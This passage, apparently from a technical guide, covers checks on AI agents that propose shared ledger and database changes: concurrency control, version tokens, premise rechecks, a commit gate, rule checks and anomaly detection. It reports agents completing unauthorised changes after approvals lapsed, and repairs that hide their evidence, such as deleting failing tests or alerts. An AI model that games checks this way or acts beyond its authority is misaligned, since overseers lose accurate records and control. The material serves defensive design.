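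Most rules in an ordinary business database may be safe to enforce without coordination. Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier, and found that 10 of its 12 rules needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence. But the analysis covers only rules that someone has written down.

### Giving each agent part of the budget

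A company can enforce a shared spending limit by dividing it between agents in advance. If the first agent may spend $6,000 and the second $4,000, each can check its own orders without contacting the other. As long as both stay within their shares, the total can't exceed $10,000. The first agent can place its $6,000 order immediately. If the second agent's order exceeds $4,000, it has to reduce the order or ask for a larger share. The agents need to coordinate only when money moves between shares.

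Splitting the budget in advance can leave money unused in one agent's share when another agent needs it. An even split would block the $6,000 order even if the second agent bought nothing, and 20 agents with $500 each could not place either order. Advance shares therefore suit many small purchases better than a few large ones. For large orders, a central check leaves less of the budget unused.

### Duplicates with different identifiers

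Separate number ranges prevent two records from having the same identifier, but they don't prevent two records of the same invoice. A key built from the supplier and invoice number will catch many of these duplicates, but it will miss one if an agent misreads invoice number "7731" as "7781". It can also miss one if the company has two records for the same supplier. Bayou's bibliography program treated it as a conflict when different publications had the same key or when one publication had different keys.

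Finding the second kind requires record matching, which compares the contents of records to estimate whether they describe the same thing. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 entries make about 50 million pairs. Matching software therefore usually groups likely matches first, such as entries for one supplier in one month, and compares fields within each group.

Suppose 1% of the pairs in such a group are duplicates. One pair has matching amounts and dates but different invoice numbers. Past records might suggest these weights:

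| Field | Duplicates with this result | Other pairs with this result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts match | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| Dates match | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Invoice numbers differ | 10% | Nearly 100% | About 0.1 |

If the fields are independent, multiplying the ratios gives about 171. The odds of a duplicate rise from 1:99 to about 171:99, a probability of 63%. Software that automatically deleted one entry would erase a real debt in more than a third of cases like this. The company may have bought two identical batches of monitors on the same day, so it would be safer to hold the second entry until someone checks whether one delivery arrived or two.

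### How often coding agents conflict

The largest measurements of conflicts between agents come from programming. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. They distinguish textual conflicts, where changes clash in the files; build conflicts, where the merged program won't compile; and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but the changes rest on incompatible assumptions.

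Researchers took pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at about the same time and merged each pair with Git, a version-control system. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same coding product, such as OpenAI Codex, and in 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products. Projects that use several products may be busier, so the mix of agents may not explain the whole gap. In 15.1% of the conflicts Git reported, both agents had created the same new file with different contents, much as two agents might each enter the same invoice.

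*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared individual pull requests with the version of the project they were meant to join. Of 107,026 requests, 27.67% had textual conflicts. The sample excludes requests that developers had already merged, so the rate for all agent work is probably lower. The conflict rate was 9.9% among requests with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% among those with a median of 25. This suggests that agents should submit small proposals, although splitting a balanced ledger entry could leave each part unbalanced.

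Neither study measured build or semantic conflicts, which can remain after a clean textual merge. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes one case with GPT-6.1 Sol in which an agent called another agent's code with an argument it didn't accept. The mismatch broke 34 tests until a third agent fixed it.

Better merge software may not help much with such conflicts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested pairs of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on two sets of programming scenarios. In the first set, when the agents worked unaware of each other, 14% of scenarios passed with Git's merge and 16% passed when a model reconciled the changes afterward, a difference of one scenario out of 50. With what the paper calls a communication oracle, the pass rates rose to 50% and 56%. In the second set, both merge methods passed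 54% of scenarios without communication and 80% with the oracle. Telling the second agent about the $6,000 order before it writes may likewise work better than asking a model to reconcile two finished orders.

### Letting agents repair their own conflicts

*CoAgent* lets agents write to live systems and undo their changes. It assigns agents a fixed order at the start and lets them work at the same time. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change affects its plan and corrects only what depends on it. If two writes happen in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them itself.

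In the budget example, the second agent might read a total of $0 and add its $5,000 order before the first agent's $6,000 order arrives. CoAgent would then notify the second agent that the total has changed, and that agent could cut its order to $4,000. The aim is serializability, meaning the final data match what the agents would have produced working one after another.

The researchers tested CoAgent on ten pairs of office and cloud-operations tasks designed to conflict, running each pair ten times. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With no coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent came within about 5% of the accuracy of running the agents one at a time, while finishing 1.4 times as fast and using 1.15 times as many tokens.

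Standard database methods saved little or no time. Locking, which makes an agent wait while another uses the same data, was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, because they often blocked each other. Optimistic concurrency control, which restarts an agent when data it read have changed, was slower than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. In the cloud-operations case where one agent copied a bad software image, a CoAgent agent repaired the copy in 6.4 seconds, while restarting the work took about 29 seconds.

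CoAgent's guarantee depends on the notified agent correctly judging whether a change matters, and the agent judged wrongly in 5 of the 100 runs. A company that used CoAgent for purchasing would still need a fixed check on the $10,000 limit, in case the second agent received the notice but kept its $5,000 order.

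## Rechecking proposals whose inputs have changed

A three-way merge does not catch stale proposals. If an agent drafts the $4,800 entry for invoice 7731 from the receiving log, and the warehouse corrects the log while the draft waits for approval, the merge finds no conflict. To catch the error, the merge software has to check whether the data the agent read has changed.

### Optimistic concurrency control

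Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting database transactions run without locks and checking them at the end. They called the method optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. A transaction has up to three phases:

1. **Read.** The transaction reads whatever it needs and writes only to private copies. The database records what it read.
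2. **Validation.** The database takes every transaction that has committed since this one began and compares what they wrote with what this one read.
3. **Write.** If nothing overlaps, the private copies become the live data. Otherwise the database discards them and the transaction starts again.

On invoice 7731, the warehouse wrote to the log after the agent read it, so validation fails and the agent starts again.

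Kung and Robinson's main example was adding entries to a large index. They calculated that one insertion would force another to restart less than 0.07% of the time. They also assumed that transactions with very long read phases would be rare. A database can keep only a limited history of past writes, so a transaction automatically fails validation if it has been reading for so long that part of the history it needs is gone. A transaction that keeps failing eventually locks the whole database and finishes alone. That is tolerable when a transaction takes milliseconds, but an agent might hold the lock for minutes while it reasons.

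### Compare-and-swap and version tokens

Compare-and-swap applies the same idea to a single item. The writer sends the new value together with the version it last read, and the database makes the change only if that version is still current. The database compares and writes in one indivisible step, so no other write can happen in between. If two agents read version 7 of an entry, the first to write creates version 8, and the other agent's write fails. Comparing versions is safer than comparing values, because a value comparison would miss an amount that changed from $4,800 to $4,000 and back.

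The accounting software QuickBooks gives each invoice a version number, called a SyncToken, and raises it with every change. Databuzz's *What is the QuickBooks SyncToken field?* explains that an update with an older token fails.

But the token has to date from when the agent read the invoice. One third-party QuickBooks connector for agents, whose code is published on Glama, takes only the invoice's identifier and the fields to change from the agent. It then fetches the invoice with its newest token and writes the update immediately. QuickBooks would therefore accept an update from an agent that read the invoice yesterday, even if the invoice had changed since. This mistake is easy to make, though one connector can't show how common it is.

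*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes rules for web services. It is one person's draft, not a standard. Under its rules, a writer must hold the token for the state from which it built the change. The token must also cover everything that could make the write unsafe if it changed, which for invoice 7731 includes the receiving log.

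### Why a version check alone suits agents badly

With a version check, any change to an input forces the agent to start again. Agents read widely and work slowly, so they encounter many changes and lose a lot of work with each restart. In the cloud-operations case from *CoAgent*, the agent setting up the trial copy began by listing the whole cluster. A second agent then repaired three services. All three repairs counted as conflicts, although the trial copy depended on only one of them. Under optimistic concurrency control, the first agent discarded about 32 seconds of work, and the failure message did not identify which part was out of date. Across the ten pairs of conflicting tasks, agents restarted an average of 0.95 times per run.

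An accounts department would have the same problem if its receiving log had one version number for the whole file. Every delivery of paper or printer ink would make the entry for invoice 7731 stale.

Version checks can also miss changes that matter, because the read set may be incomplete. *S-Bus* builds each agent's read set by recording which items and versions the agent fetches from its server, but it misses anything the agent reads elsewhere. According to *CoAgent*, S-Bus missed 74% of the reads in its own test on programming tasks.

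### Checking whether a change matters

Kung and Robinson noted that other methods might work better when a system knows what its data mean. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds on that possibility with a system called ATR. When a version changes, ATR checks whether the agent's reasons still hold.

Their main example is an agent that proposes an £80 refund and waits for approval. ATR stores four things about it:

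- **Evidence** is what the agent observed: the order arrived, it was defective, nobody has refunded it, it cost £80, and the agent's refund limit is £100.
- **Premises** are the conditions that must stay true for the refund to be justified. Here the order must have arrived with a defect, no refund may exist yet, £80 must be within the limit, and the agent must have authority to issue refunds.
- **Intent** is the proposed action, "issue an £80 refund".
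- **Effect** is the refund that actually goes out.

Each premise is a small test that software can run. ATR does not rely on the agent's written explanation. When a piece of evidence changes, ATR follows stored links from it to any pending action and reruns the premises that depend on that evidence. There are four possible outcomes. *Keep* leaves the action as it is, *refresh* updates a detail that doesn't affect the decision, *replan* sends the task back to the agent, and *block* stops the action. If several apply, ATR uses the most severe.

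| Change while the refund waits | Effect on the premises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | Keep |
| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | The defect premise is false | Replan |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | £80 exceeds the limit | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | The "no refund yet" premise is false | Block |

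A plain version check would reject the refund in all five cases. For invoice 7731, ATR could keep the entry when a paper delivery changes the log, but send it back when the number of monitors falls to 10.

### What ATR's guarantee requires

Lyu and colleagues argue that ATR will never commit an action whose critical premise is false, as long as five conditions hold:

1. Every piece of evidence that could affect the action has a recorded link to it.
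2. The test for each premise gives the right answer.
3. Any change that could alter a premise also changes the version token.
4. The token that ATR sends with the action belongs to the same reading of the data that it tested.
5. The target system accepts the action only if every required token still matches at the moment of writing.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet. In one test, the researchers randomly removed the only link between an action and a critical piece of evidence. When they did this in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions went through, so almost every missing link led to an unsafe action. ATR can reduce this risk by linking an action to everything the agent received, though this causes more rechecks and doesn't help if nobody wrote down the relevant premise.

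In the main test, ATR gave the intended outcome in all 210,000 runs. With no check, all 126,000 invalid actions went ahead. Rejecting every action whose inputs had changed version stopped those but also sent back all 84,000 actions that were still valid. The evidence is narrower than these totals suggest, because the runs repeat 15 hand-written cases, with five changes in each of three scenarios (refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing). The researchers wrote both the premises and the correct answers, and no language model took part. The test therefore shows that ATR applies its rules correctly, but not whether agents or developers can write the right premises for real tasks.

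### Harmful and harmless changes on a real database

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested similar checks on PostgreSQL. Its benchmark, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access. The benchmark pairs changes that make an operation unsafe with changes that leave it safe.

For example, an agent is about to put a data snapshot into official use because the snapshot passed validation. Before the agent writes, a harmful change sets the snapshot's validation status to "failed", while a harmless one changes only an audit number. Either change moves the snapshot's row from version 17 to version 18. Another harmless change adds a note in a different table and does not change the row's version.

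| Check at the moment of writing | Harmless changes blocked | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the database changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this row's version changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions for this operation hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

All three checks stopped every harmful change that the written conditions covered. The 80% figure depends on the test's design, since four-fifths of the harmless changes altered the row itself. A company that stores each delivery in its own row would see fewer false rejections than one with a single version number for its whole receiving log.

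The condition-based check did worse on five hazards that its conditions left out:

- a new reference to a file that the agent is about to delete
- an approval that has expired
- a newer snapshot that is already in use
- a key change that is already under way
- a computing quota that has run out

It let all five through in every trial. The version check blocked three of them because those changes altered the row, but it missed the new file reference and the exhausted quota, which were in other tables.

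A version check gives some protection against problems that nobody thought to write down. A condition-based check loses that protection but rejects fewer valid proposals. As a compromise, ATR replans or blocks when a linked input changes and no precise test exists for it. A ledger could similarly ignore changes to fields that someone has declared harmless and send the proposal back after any other change.

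### Who supplies the version number

Zheng and colleagues tested two forms of the version check on the same model-written proposals. The check let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions when the model stated which version it had read. It let none through when the runtime, the software that runs the agent's tools, recorded the version as it delivered the data.

The failures happened when a model copied the version number wrongly. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. A harmful change then moves the row to version 18. The check compares 18 with 18 and allows the write. If the model had copied 17 correctly, the check would have blocked it.

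The 4.9% is an average over equal numbers of proposals from Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, and Phi-4-mini accounts for nearly all of it. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. All three are small models, compressed to run on local hardware, and a frontier model would probably copy a version number more reliably. But the runtime can record the version with very little overhead, so there is little reason to depend on the model. Timing also matters, as the QuickBooks connector shows. Software supplies its token, but only after the agent has finished deciding.

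Stronger models still act on outdated information. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave agents tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
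|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a notice, the agents could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes using their ordinary tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases, and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The models almost always stopped once they received a notice, so the software should send one instead of waiting for the agent to check for changes.

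### The gap between check and write

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the write happens. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that read the current data, checked them and then wrote in a separate step. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the rate never exceeded 0.2%, because the gap between check and write was much shorter than the time the agent spent thinking. Checking just before the write removes most of the risk, and combining the check and the write in one step removes the rest for data in the same row.

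Inputs stored in another table need more care to recheck. The researchers studied an agent that may delete a file only if nothing refers to it. They changed the delete command to include a search for references, which worked for references that already existed. But if another program was in the middle of adding one, the database could search an older snapshot of the data and miss it. The agent wrongly deleted the file in all 100 such trials. Locking the file's row before searching prevented every wrong deletion and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. This works only if every program that adds references takes the same lock. For invoice 7731, the merge software and the warehouse's software could both lock the purchase order before posting an entry or correcting a count.

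A lock in one database does not prevent changes to data in another. Lyu and colleagues ran a scripted case in which the refund policy changed after ATR's check. The order had not changed, so a check on the order's version let the refund through all 100 times. Adding the policy's token to the final check stopped the refund all 100 times, but this works only if the system that sends the refund can verify that token.

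Santos-Grueiro's alternative is a reservation. The system that holds the approval issues a single-use permit that covers one exact change and has an expiry time, and the target system uses up the permit in the same step as the write. The drawback is that a permit can remain valid after its approval ends. If a manager withdraws approval a minute after the system issues a ten-minute permit, the agent can still make the change during the remaining nine.

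Software also has to check the facts against each other. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still active and version 8 is current, so software that checks those two facts separately would allow the change even though no active approval covers that version.

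### Explaining a rejection to the agent

A rejected agent may submit the same proposal again. Zheng and colleagues measured how often four small models did this when no retry could be safe. When the rejection message reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2% of the time. Including current data instead lowered the rate to 26.6%. The rate was 5.2% when the message reported that a required condition had failed and included current data, and 1.6% when it named the condition and its current value. The database would block these retries anyway, but each one uses time and tokens. A message such as "The receiving log now lists 10 monitors, not 12" is therefore more useful than "version conflict".

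### When the inputs have not changed

Version checks and ATR both respond to changes in the inputs, so they can miss an agent's misreading of an unchanged input. Suppose the log lists 10 monitors all along and the agent reads 12. The log stays at version 3, so a version check accepts the $4,800 entry. ATR accepts it too, because it reruns a premise only when the evidence behind it has changed.

An agent that never opens the log gets through as well, because a correction to the log changes nothing in its read set.

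Conditions checked on every write, like those in ShiftGuard, could catch both errors if someone had written one requiring the billed quantity to match the received quantity. That condition compares the entry with the log, so it works even if the log has never changed.

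## Checking records against rules

Most ledgers start with rules simpler than comparing the billed quantity with the received quantity. Software can check every proposal against them in milliseconds, with the same result every time.

### From field types to double entry

The table lists common checks, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Example rule | Error it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The amount is a number | "Forty-eight hundred" in the amount field |
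| Required field | Every payable names a supplier | A payable with no supplier |
| Reference | The supplier exists in the supplier table | A payable to supplier 281, when the company has only a 218 |
| Range | The amount is between $0 and $10,000 | $480,000, from a lost decimal point |
| Condition across records | Invoices on a purchase order never exceed the order | A second $4,800 invoice on the same order |
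| Control total | The day's 50 entries add up to the total of the 50 invoices | An invoice that the agent skipped |
| Double entry | Debits equal credits | A debit of $4,800 with a credit of $8,400 |

The $4,800 entry for invoice 7731 passes all seven.

A database can enforce the first four checks through constraints that run on every write. This is safer than putting them in the accounting application, because an agent that writes directly to the database would bypass the application. The double-entry check has to wait until the whole entry is written, since an entry is unbalanced after its first line.

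A control total only works if it comes from a source other than the agent's entries. If the agent adds up its own 50 entries, the total will match even if it skipped an invoice and entered another twice. A total taken from the invoices would usually expose that, but it would miss the wrong entry for invoice 7731, because the invoice and the entry both show $4,800. It would also miss errors that cancel out, such as one entry that is $90 too high and another that is $90 too low.

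### What double entry misses

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction at least twice, as debits and credits of equal value. When clerks copied both amounts by hand, this caught many slips. Swapping two neighbouring digits always creates a difference divisible by nine, so a gap of $3,600 would suggest to a bookkeeper that someone had written $4,800 as $8,400. When software writes the matching credit itself, the check no longer catches these slips.

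An entry still balances when it is posted to the wrong account. Suppose an agent finds the correct amount for invoice 7731, $4,000, but posts it to repairs instead of equipment. The debit and credit still match. If the company spreads the cost of equipment over four years, it should record $1,000 a year. Instead it records $4,000 now, which makes this year's costs $3,000 too high and each of the next three years' costs $1,000 too low. The books also balance when an entry is made twice, when its debit and credit are reversed, or when the whole invoice is missing.

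Agents seem to make this kind of mistake often. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), which tests models on accounting for crypto-assets, reported wrong amounts in only 198 of 4,248 runs, but the most important account was wrong in 1,997. Usually the agent's entry had the right number of lines but substituted one account for another. Classifying crypto-assets is probably harder than classifying monitors, so the error rate for ordinary invoices may be much lower.

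A company could write a rule that sends any repair over $2,500 to a person. The rule would catch the monitors, but it would also catch every genuine large repair.

### Mnemosyne's separation of proposing and committing

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, describe a system that separates proposing from committing, much as the Clark-Wilson model does. Anything may propose a change, but only one piece of software, the gate, may commit it, and it runs the same fixed checks whoever sent the proposal. For a new payable, it would work like this:

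1. The gate reads the proposal. It checks which company the proposal belongs to, whether its key against double application has already been used, and which records it claims, such as "supplier 218, invoice 7731".
2. It reads the current state of the ledger. This leaves out entries that someone has reversed or replaced, as well as proposals that have not been admitted.
3. It applies the declared constraints. These cover whether the invoice may move from its present status to the new one, whether the proposal's assumptions still hold, and whether the records it depends on are still in force. A reversal must not strand later entries that rely on the original.
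4. If another proposal claims the same records, the gate handles them one at a time or rejects one.
5. It adds an accepted change to a permanent log and updates the current state in a single step. For a rejected proposal, it stores the reason.

In one example, an agent tries to charge a $250 hotel deposit a second time by giving the payment provider a new key. The gate still rejects the charge because the proposal names a deposit that the agent has already charged or queued.

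Chang and Geng prove that the log satisfies the constraints regardless of the model's quality. The log begins with valid records, only the gate can add to it, and the gate adds only changes that pass, so the log stays valid. In a test with 60 scripted proposals, committing everything let in 37 invalid changes, while the gate admitted only the 23 valid ones. A proposer that imitated a planning program got 8 of its 10 proposals accepted, and a hostile one got 1 of 10.

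An ordinary database provides part of this protection. Chang and Geng list nine hazards and judge that a database such as PostgreSQL would stop duplicate keys and references to missing records without extra work. Three others, including illegal changes of status, need the company to write code. The database would partly handle repeated outside actions, such as a second payment request, and miss the remaining three hazards, including stale proposals. Chang and Geng assessed the design and did not measure a live database.

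### Repairs that delete the evidence

An agent told to clear an alert can do so by deleting the alert. A coding agent can make a failing test suite pass by removing the tests that fail. An ordinary check may accept either change because the alert or test failures no longer appear.

Mnemosyne has a rule against repairs that hide the evidence that triggered them. The gate admits a repair only if the constraints confirm that the failure is resolved, or if the evidence of the failure stays in force and searchable afterward. If it can't establish either, it should reject the repair or send it to a person. In a test with 20 repairs that hid their own evidence, two simpler systems committed all 20. Mnemosyne blocked all 20 and still admitted eight genuine repairs.

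For invoice 7731, the evidence might be a warning that the supplier billed 12 monitors and the warehouse received 10. The gate would stop an agent from closing the warning without resolving the mismatch. But the protection depends on how the company defines "resolved". If the test only compares the two quantities, an agent could pass by changing the receiving log to 12, unless the company keeps the duties of resolving warnings and editing the log separate.

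### What Mnemosyne's results depend on

Chang and Geng also tried the gate on live models. They gave factory-scheduling problems to Claude, GPT and two versions of DeepSeek, and collected 80 proposals. Half were plans made before work began, and half were responses to a disruption partway through. The gate admitted 24 of the responses and rejected 16. In one rejected response, the model changed two steps when the limit was one. None of the 80 proposals led to an invalid commit.

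The design should produce zero invalid commits, because a commit is invalid if it breaks a declared constraint and the gate tests those constraints before every commit. The result is evidence that the code works and that these models did not get around it. It does not show that the admitted schedules were good, and the paper does not claim that they were. On one machine, the checks reduced the number of operations per second by only 5.2% to 6.6%.

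The main limit is that every guarantee covers only the declared constraints. Mnemosyne would admit the $4,800 entry unless someone had declared the rule about quantities. Even with that rule, it would have to treat the receiving log as accurate, because it does not guarantee that recorded observations match the physical world.

Chang and Geng argue that it is feasible to write enough constraints because software can generate many of them from information the company already keeps, such as a list of permitted status changes. Others need only a short declaration, such as which evidence a proposal must include. In their system, only a small minority needed hand-written code. That minority may matter most for catching believable errors, though, because it contains the business rules.

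### Pricing missed errors in Brazilian accounts

In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) measured what such gaps cost. Their benchmark, malha, generates a full year of accounts for an invented Brazilian company, including invoices, journal entries, monthly balances and tax filings. It plants defects and, for most kinds, recomputes everything that depends on them so that the accounts still agree. Likewise, once a wrong entry merges into a real ledger, the totals include the error and can no longer reveal it.

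A program then prices each audit in reais (R$):

loss = expected fines for missed defects + R$250 × number of false findings

The fine for an unbalanced entry is 0.5% of the company's annual revenue. For a private expense recorded as a business cost, the fine is 175% of the amount multiplied by the chance that the tax authority acts, assumed to be 15% in the main results. Missing a R$40,000 expense of this kind would therefore cost R$10,500.

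In the first study, each of 30 companies had one defect that the rules covered and one that needed judgement, such as income recorded in the wrong period or a tax credit the company could not claim. The rules caught 28 of the 30 defects they covered and raised 11 false findings. They caught none of the other 30 because they had no checks for them. The better of the two main AI agents, labelled gemini-hydrogen in the paper, caught 57.8% of each kind. Its average loss was still higher than the rules' (R$12,331 against R$9,140), though the difference was within the margin of error. The agent could run the rules as a tool, but it often used up its 60 tool calls without reporting anything.

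Four types of defect had seemed to need judgement partly because nobody had written rules for them. For a later set of 30 companies, Theodoro and Theodoro wrote four more rules, which found every defect of these types in the books. That result overstates how well the rules would work on real records, because they share a list of keywords with the program that planted the defects. A real private expense is unlikely to carry a label from that list.

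### When adding an agent to the rules pays

The last study used 60 new companies with poor-quality scans of their documents. It compared the stronger rules alone with the same rules plus an agent running GLM-5.3-flash, an inexpensive model. The agent added 9 true findings and 123 false ones. The combination cost less than the rules alone for 9 companies, more for 45, and the same for 6.

If an accountant could dismiss a false finding for R$250, the agent still saved an average of R$679 per company, though the margin of error included zero. The saving came from a few valuable catches. At R$1,500 per false finding, the higher price in the study, the agent lost R$1,883 per company. The R$679 saving implies that the nine extra catches avoided about R$71,500 in expected fines. Dividing this by the 123 false findings gives a break-even price of about R$581 each. A company using the agent as a merge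 check would also have to count the delay to every correct proposal it held up.

The same model was more useful when it only transcribed each scanned page and left the decisions to the rules. This arrangement found 121 of the 123 planted defects. It cost less than using the rules plus the agent in 54 companies, and it did not cost more in any company.

The agent might do better where the wording of a document defeats a rule. To test this, Theodoro and Theodoro planted defects in 30 more companies and reworded four types to avoid the rules' keywords and patterns. They used clean scans and compared the rules with an agent that read text:

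| Reworded defect | Rules found | Agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date written with the month as a word | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Leisure item on a business-travel receipt | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Purchase that does not qualify for a tax credit | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Private expense in the company's books | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The agent cost R$7,514 less per company than the rules, but this advantage came entirely from defects in date format. Without them, the agent cost R$927 more, a difference within the margin of error. Adding one more date pattern to the rules would probably remove the agent's advantage, although nobody ran the rules with it. On the three defect types where the meaning was harder to recognise, the agent found 20 of 45.

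Theodoro and Theodoro call all these results exploratory, meaning they suggest conclusions without confirming them. In the first study, the agents could open a file that listed the types of planted defect. For the last study, the researchers decided in advance that results could count as confirmed only if separate checking software found every planted defect in the 60 companies. It missed 2 of 123, so none of the results from those companies can count as confirmed. The comparison on reworded defects depended partly on the same companies.

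The 123 false findings also call for caution. Nobody checked them by hand, and the agent was told that rejected findings carried no penalty, which may have encouraged it to guess. The study ran one cheap model once per company, so a stronger model with better instructions might do better.

### Models that write the rules

Models can help people come up with rules. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) describes LeDQER, a system that starts from a bad record that earlier checks missed. A model writes rules meant to catch the error. Software discards any rule that does not run or does not catch the original error, measures how well the rest work on similar errors, and removes overlapping ones. The remaining rules then run without the model.

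One example is a postal code written as "A-1220" when a company wants "1220". A rule against codes that begin with "A-" catches this record and others like it, but misses "A6020". In a harder case from the Austrian Post, someone confuses the cities of Lienz and Linz. Both names are valid, so a rule has to compare the city with the rest of the address.

Glock and colleagues tested three fairly small models on five datasets. They scored the rules with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a rule misses errors or flags correct values. The average was 0.66, with 0.87 for rules that catch unwanted extra text in a field and 0.4 for rules that catch contradictions between fields. Giving the models the faulty column and its error type raised the average by 0.33, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the error.

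Even when limited to rules that had raised no false alarms, the finished rule sets caught at least half of the bad records in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, which held tax records, accepting six false alarms raised the share caught from about 30% to 99.58%.

LeDQER can learn from an error only after somebody notices it. A returned parcel exposes a wrong address, but an $800 overstatement may never cause a failure. The test covered errors visible within a single record, but the rule that would stop the $4,800 entry has to check a different table, the receiving log.

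A model can also write a bad rule. One sample rule in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), for a table of cell measurements, requires the score for normal nucleoli to be lower than the score for mitoses (cell divisions). Software can easily check this rule, but it isn't clear why it should be true. Before letting a new rule block proposals, a company should test it on old, correct records and have someone who knows the business read it.

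### Flagging records that look unusual

*Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) points out that rule-based tests of ledger entries find only the patterns auditors already know. Anomaly detection instead learns what past records look like and flags records that differ from them.

The simplest version sets a threshold from past amounts. Suppose a supplier's last 200 invoices averaged $4,500, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of $900. A common choice is to flag anything more than three standard deviations from the average, here below $1,800 or above $7,200. This check would pass the wrong amount for invoice 7731, $4,800, which is one-third of a standard deviation from the average. It would also pass the correct amount, $4,000, which is farther from the average, at more than half a standard deviation. If the supplier had been overbilling for years, the average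 would already include the overbilling.

Tightening the threshold quickly produces false alarms because errors are rare. *Auto-Test* (2025), which learns constraints from existing tables, includes a test set of 1,200 real table columns, 40 of which contain errors. A check that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean columns would raise 58 false alarms, more than the 40 columns with real errors. *Auto-Test* therefore compares methods partly at the threshold where 80% of their flags are correct.

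Auditors often set the threshold by how many entries they have time to read. Software ranks every entry by how unusual it is, and they review the top 100 or 1,000. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted 4,200 anomalies in a real ledger of about 280,000 postings. The five types of anomaly included extreme amounts, accounts that nobody had used before and unusual pairs of accounts. Three detectors each put an average of 98 planted anomalies in their top 100, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were postings to a never-used account. A detector that compares each posting with its nearest neighbours found only a third as many anomalies, but they were spread across several types.

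Errors in how records relate to each other were much harder to find. In a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, some entries settled a debt but referred to an unrelated transaction. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked none of these higher than 4,641st. Even a model trained on labelled examples ranked none of them in its top 1,000, probably because it processed each line separately, without the transaction it referred to.

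Duplicates can look especially ordinary. In the four real ledgers, between 3.9% and 19.8% of postings repeated every recorded detail of an earlier one. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a posting by its distance from the fifth most similar one, so a posting with five identical copies scores zero, the least suspicious score. Posting the monitors to repairs would probably look normal too, since companies often record repairs.

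Reviewer feedback did not broaden the search much. When Gronewald and colleagues retrained a detector on review results from the synthetic ledger, it found 68.3 anomalies per 100 reviews instead of 40.0. But the average number of anomaly types it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

### Tests with believable errors

Many of the anomalies in these tests are unusual by design, so the results may overstate how well detectors would catch a believable mistake. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) describes an alternative, a system called TableEG that uses a model to generate errors resembling real ones. Three existing detectors performed about as well on its errors as on real ones, which suggests that a company could use generated errors to test its own checks. But the real errors in such a comparison are ones that somebody noticed, so the test may leave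 out the most believable mistakes.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested several layers of checks on synthetic data built to resemble measurements collected from scientific papers. The data contained deliberate errors, such as swapped labels, changed units and misread digits, in 15% of the records. Together, the layers caught 81% of the errors, and 85% of the records they flagged were wrong. The layer that compared different reports of the same material caught 58% of the errors on its own, and 98% of its flags were correct.

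For materials with only one or two reports, the combined layers still caught 75% to 79%. Scientific measurements may be easier to check than invoices, because physical laws connect one value with another.

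## Checking records against independent evidence

Someone has to count the monitors in a warehouse, and the check has to use that count, because the amount on an invoice doesn't determine how many monitors are there.

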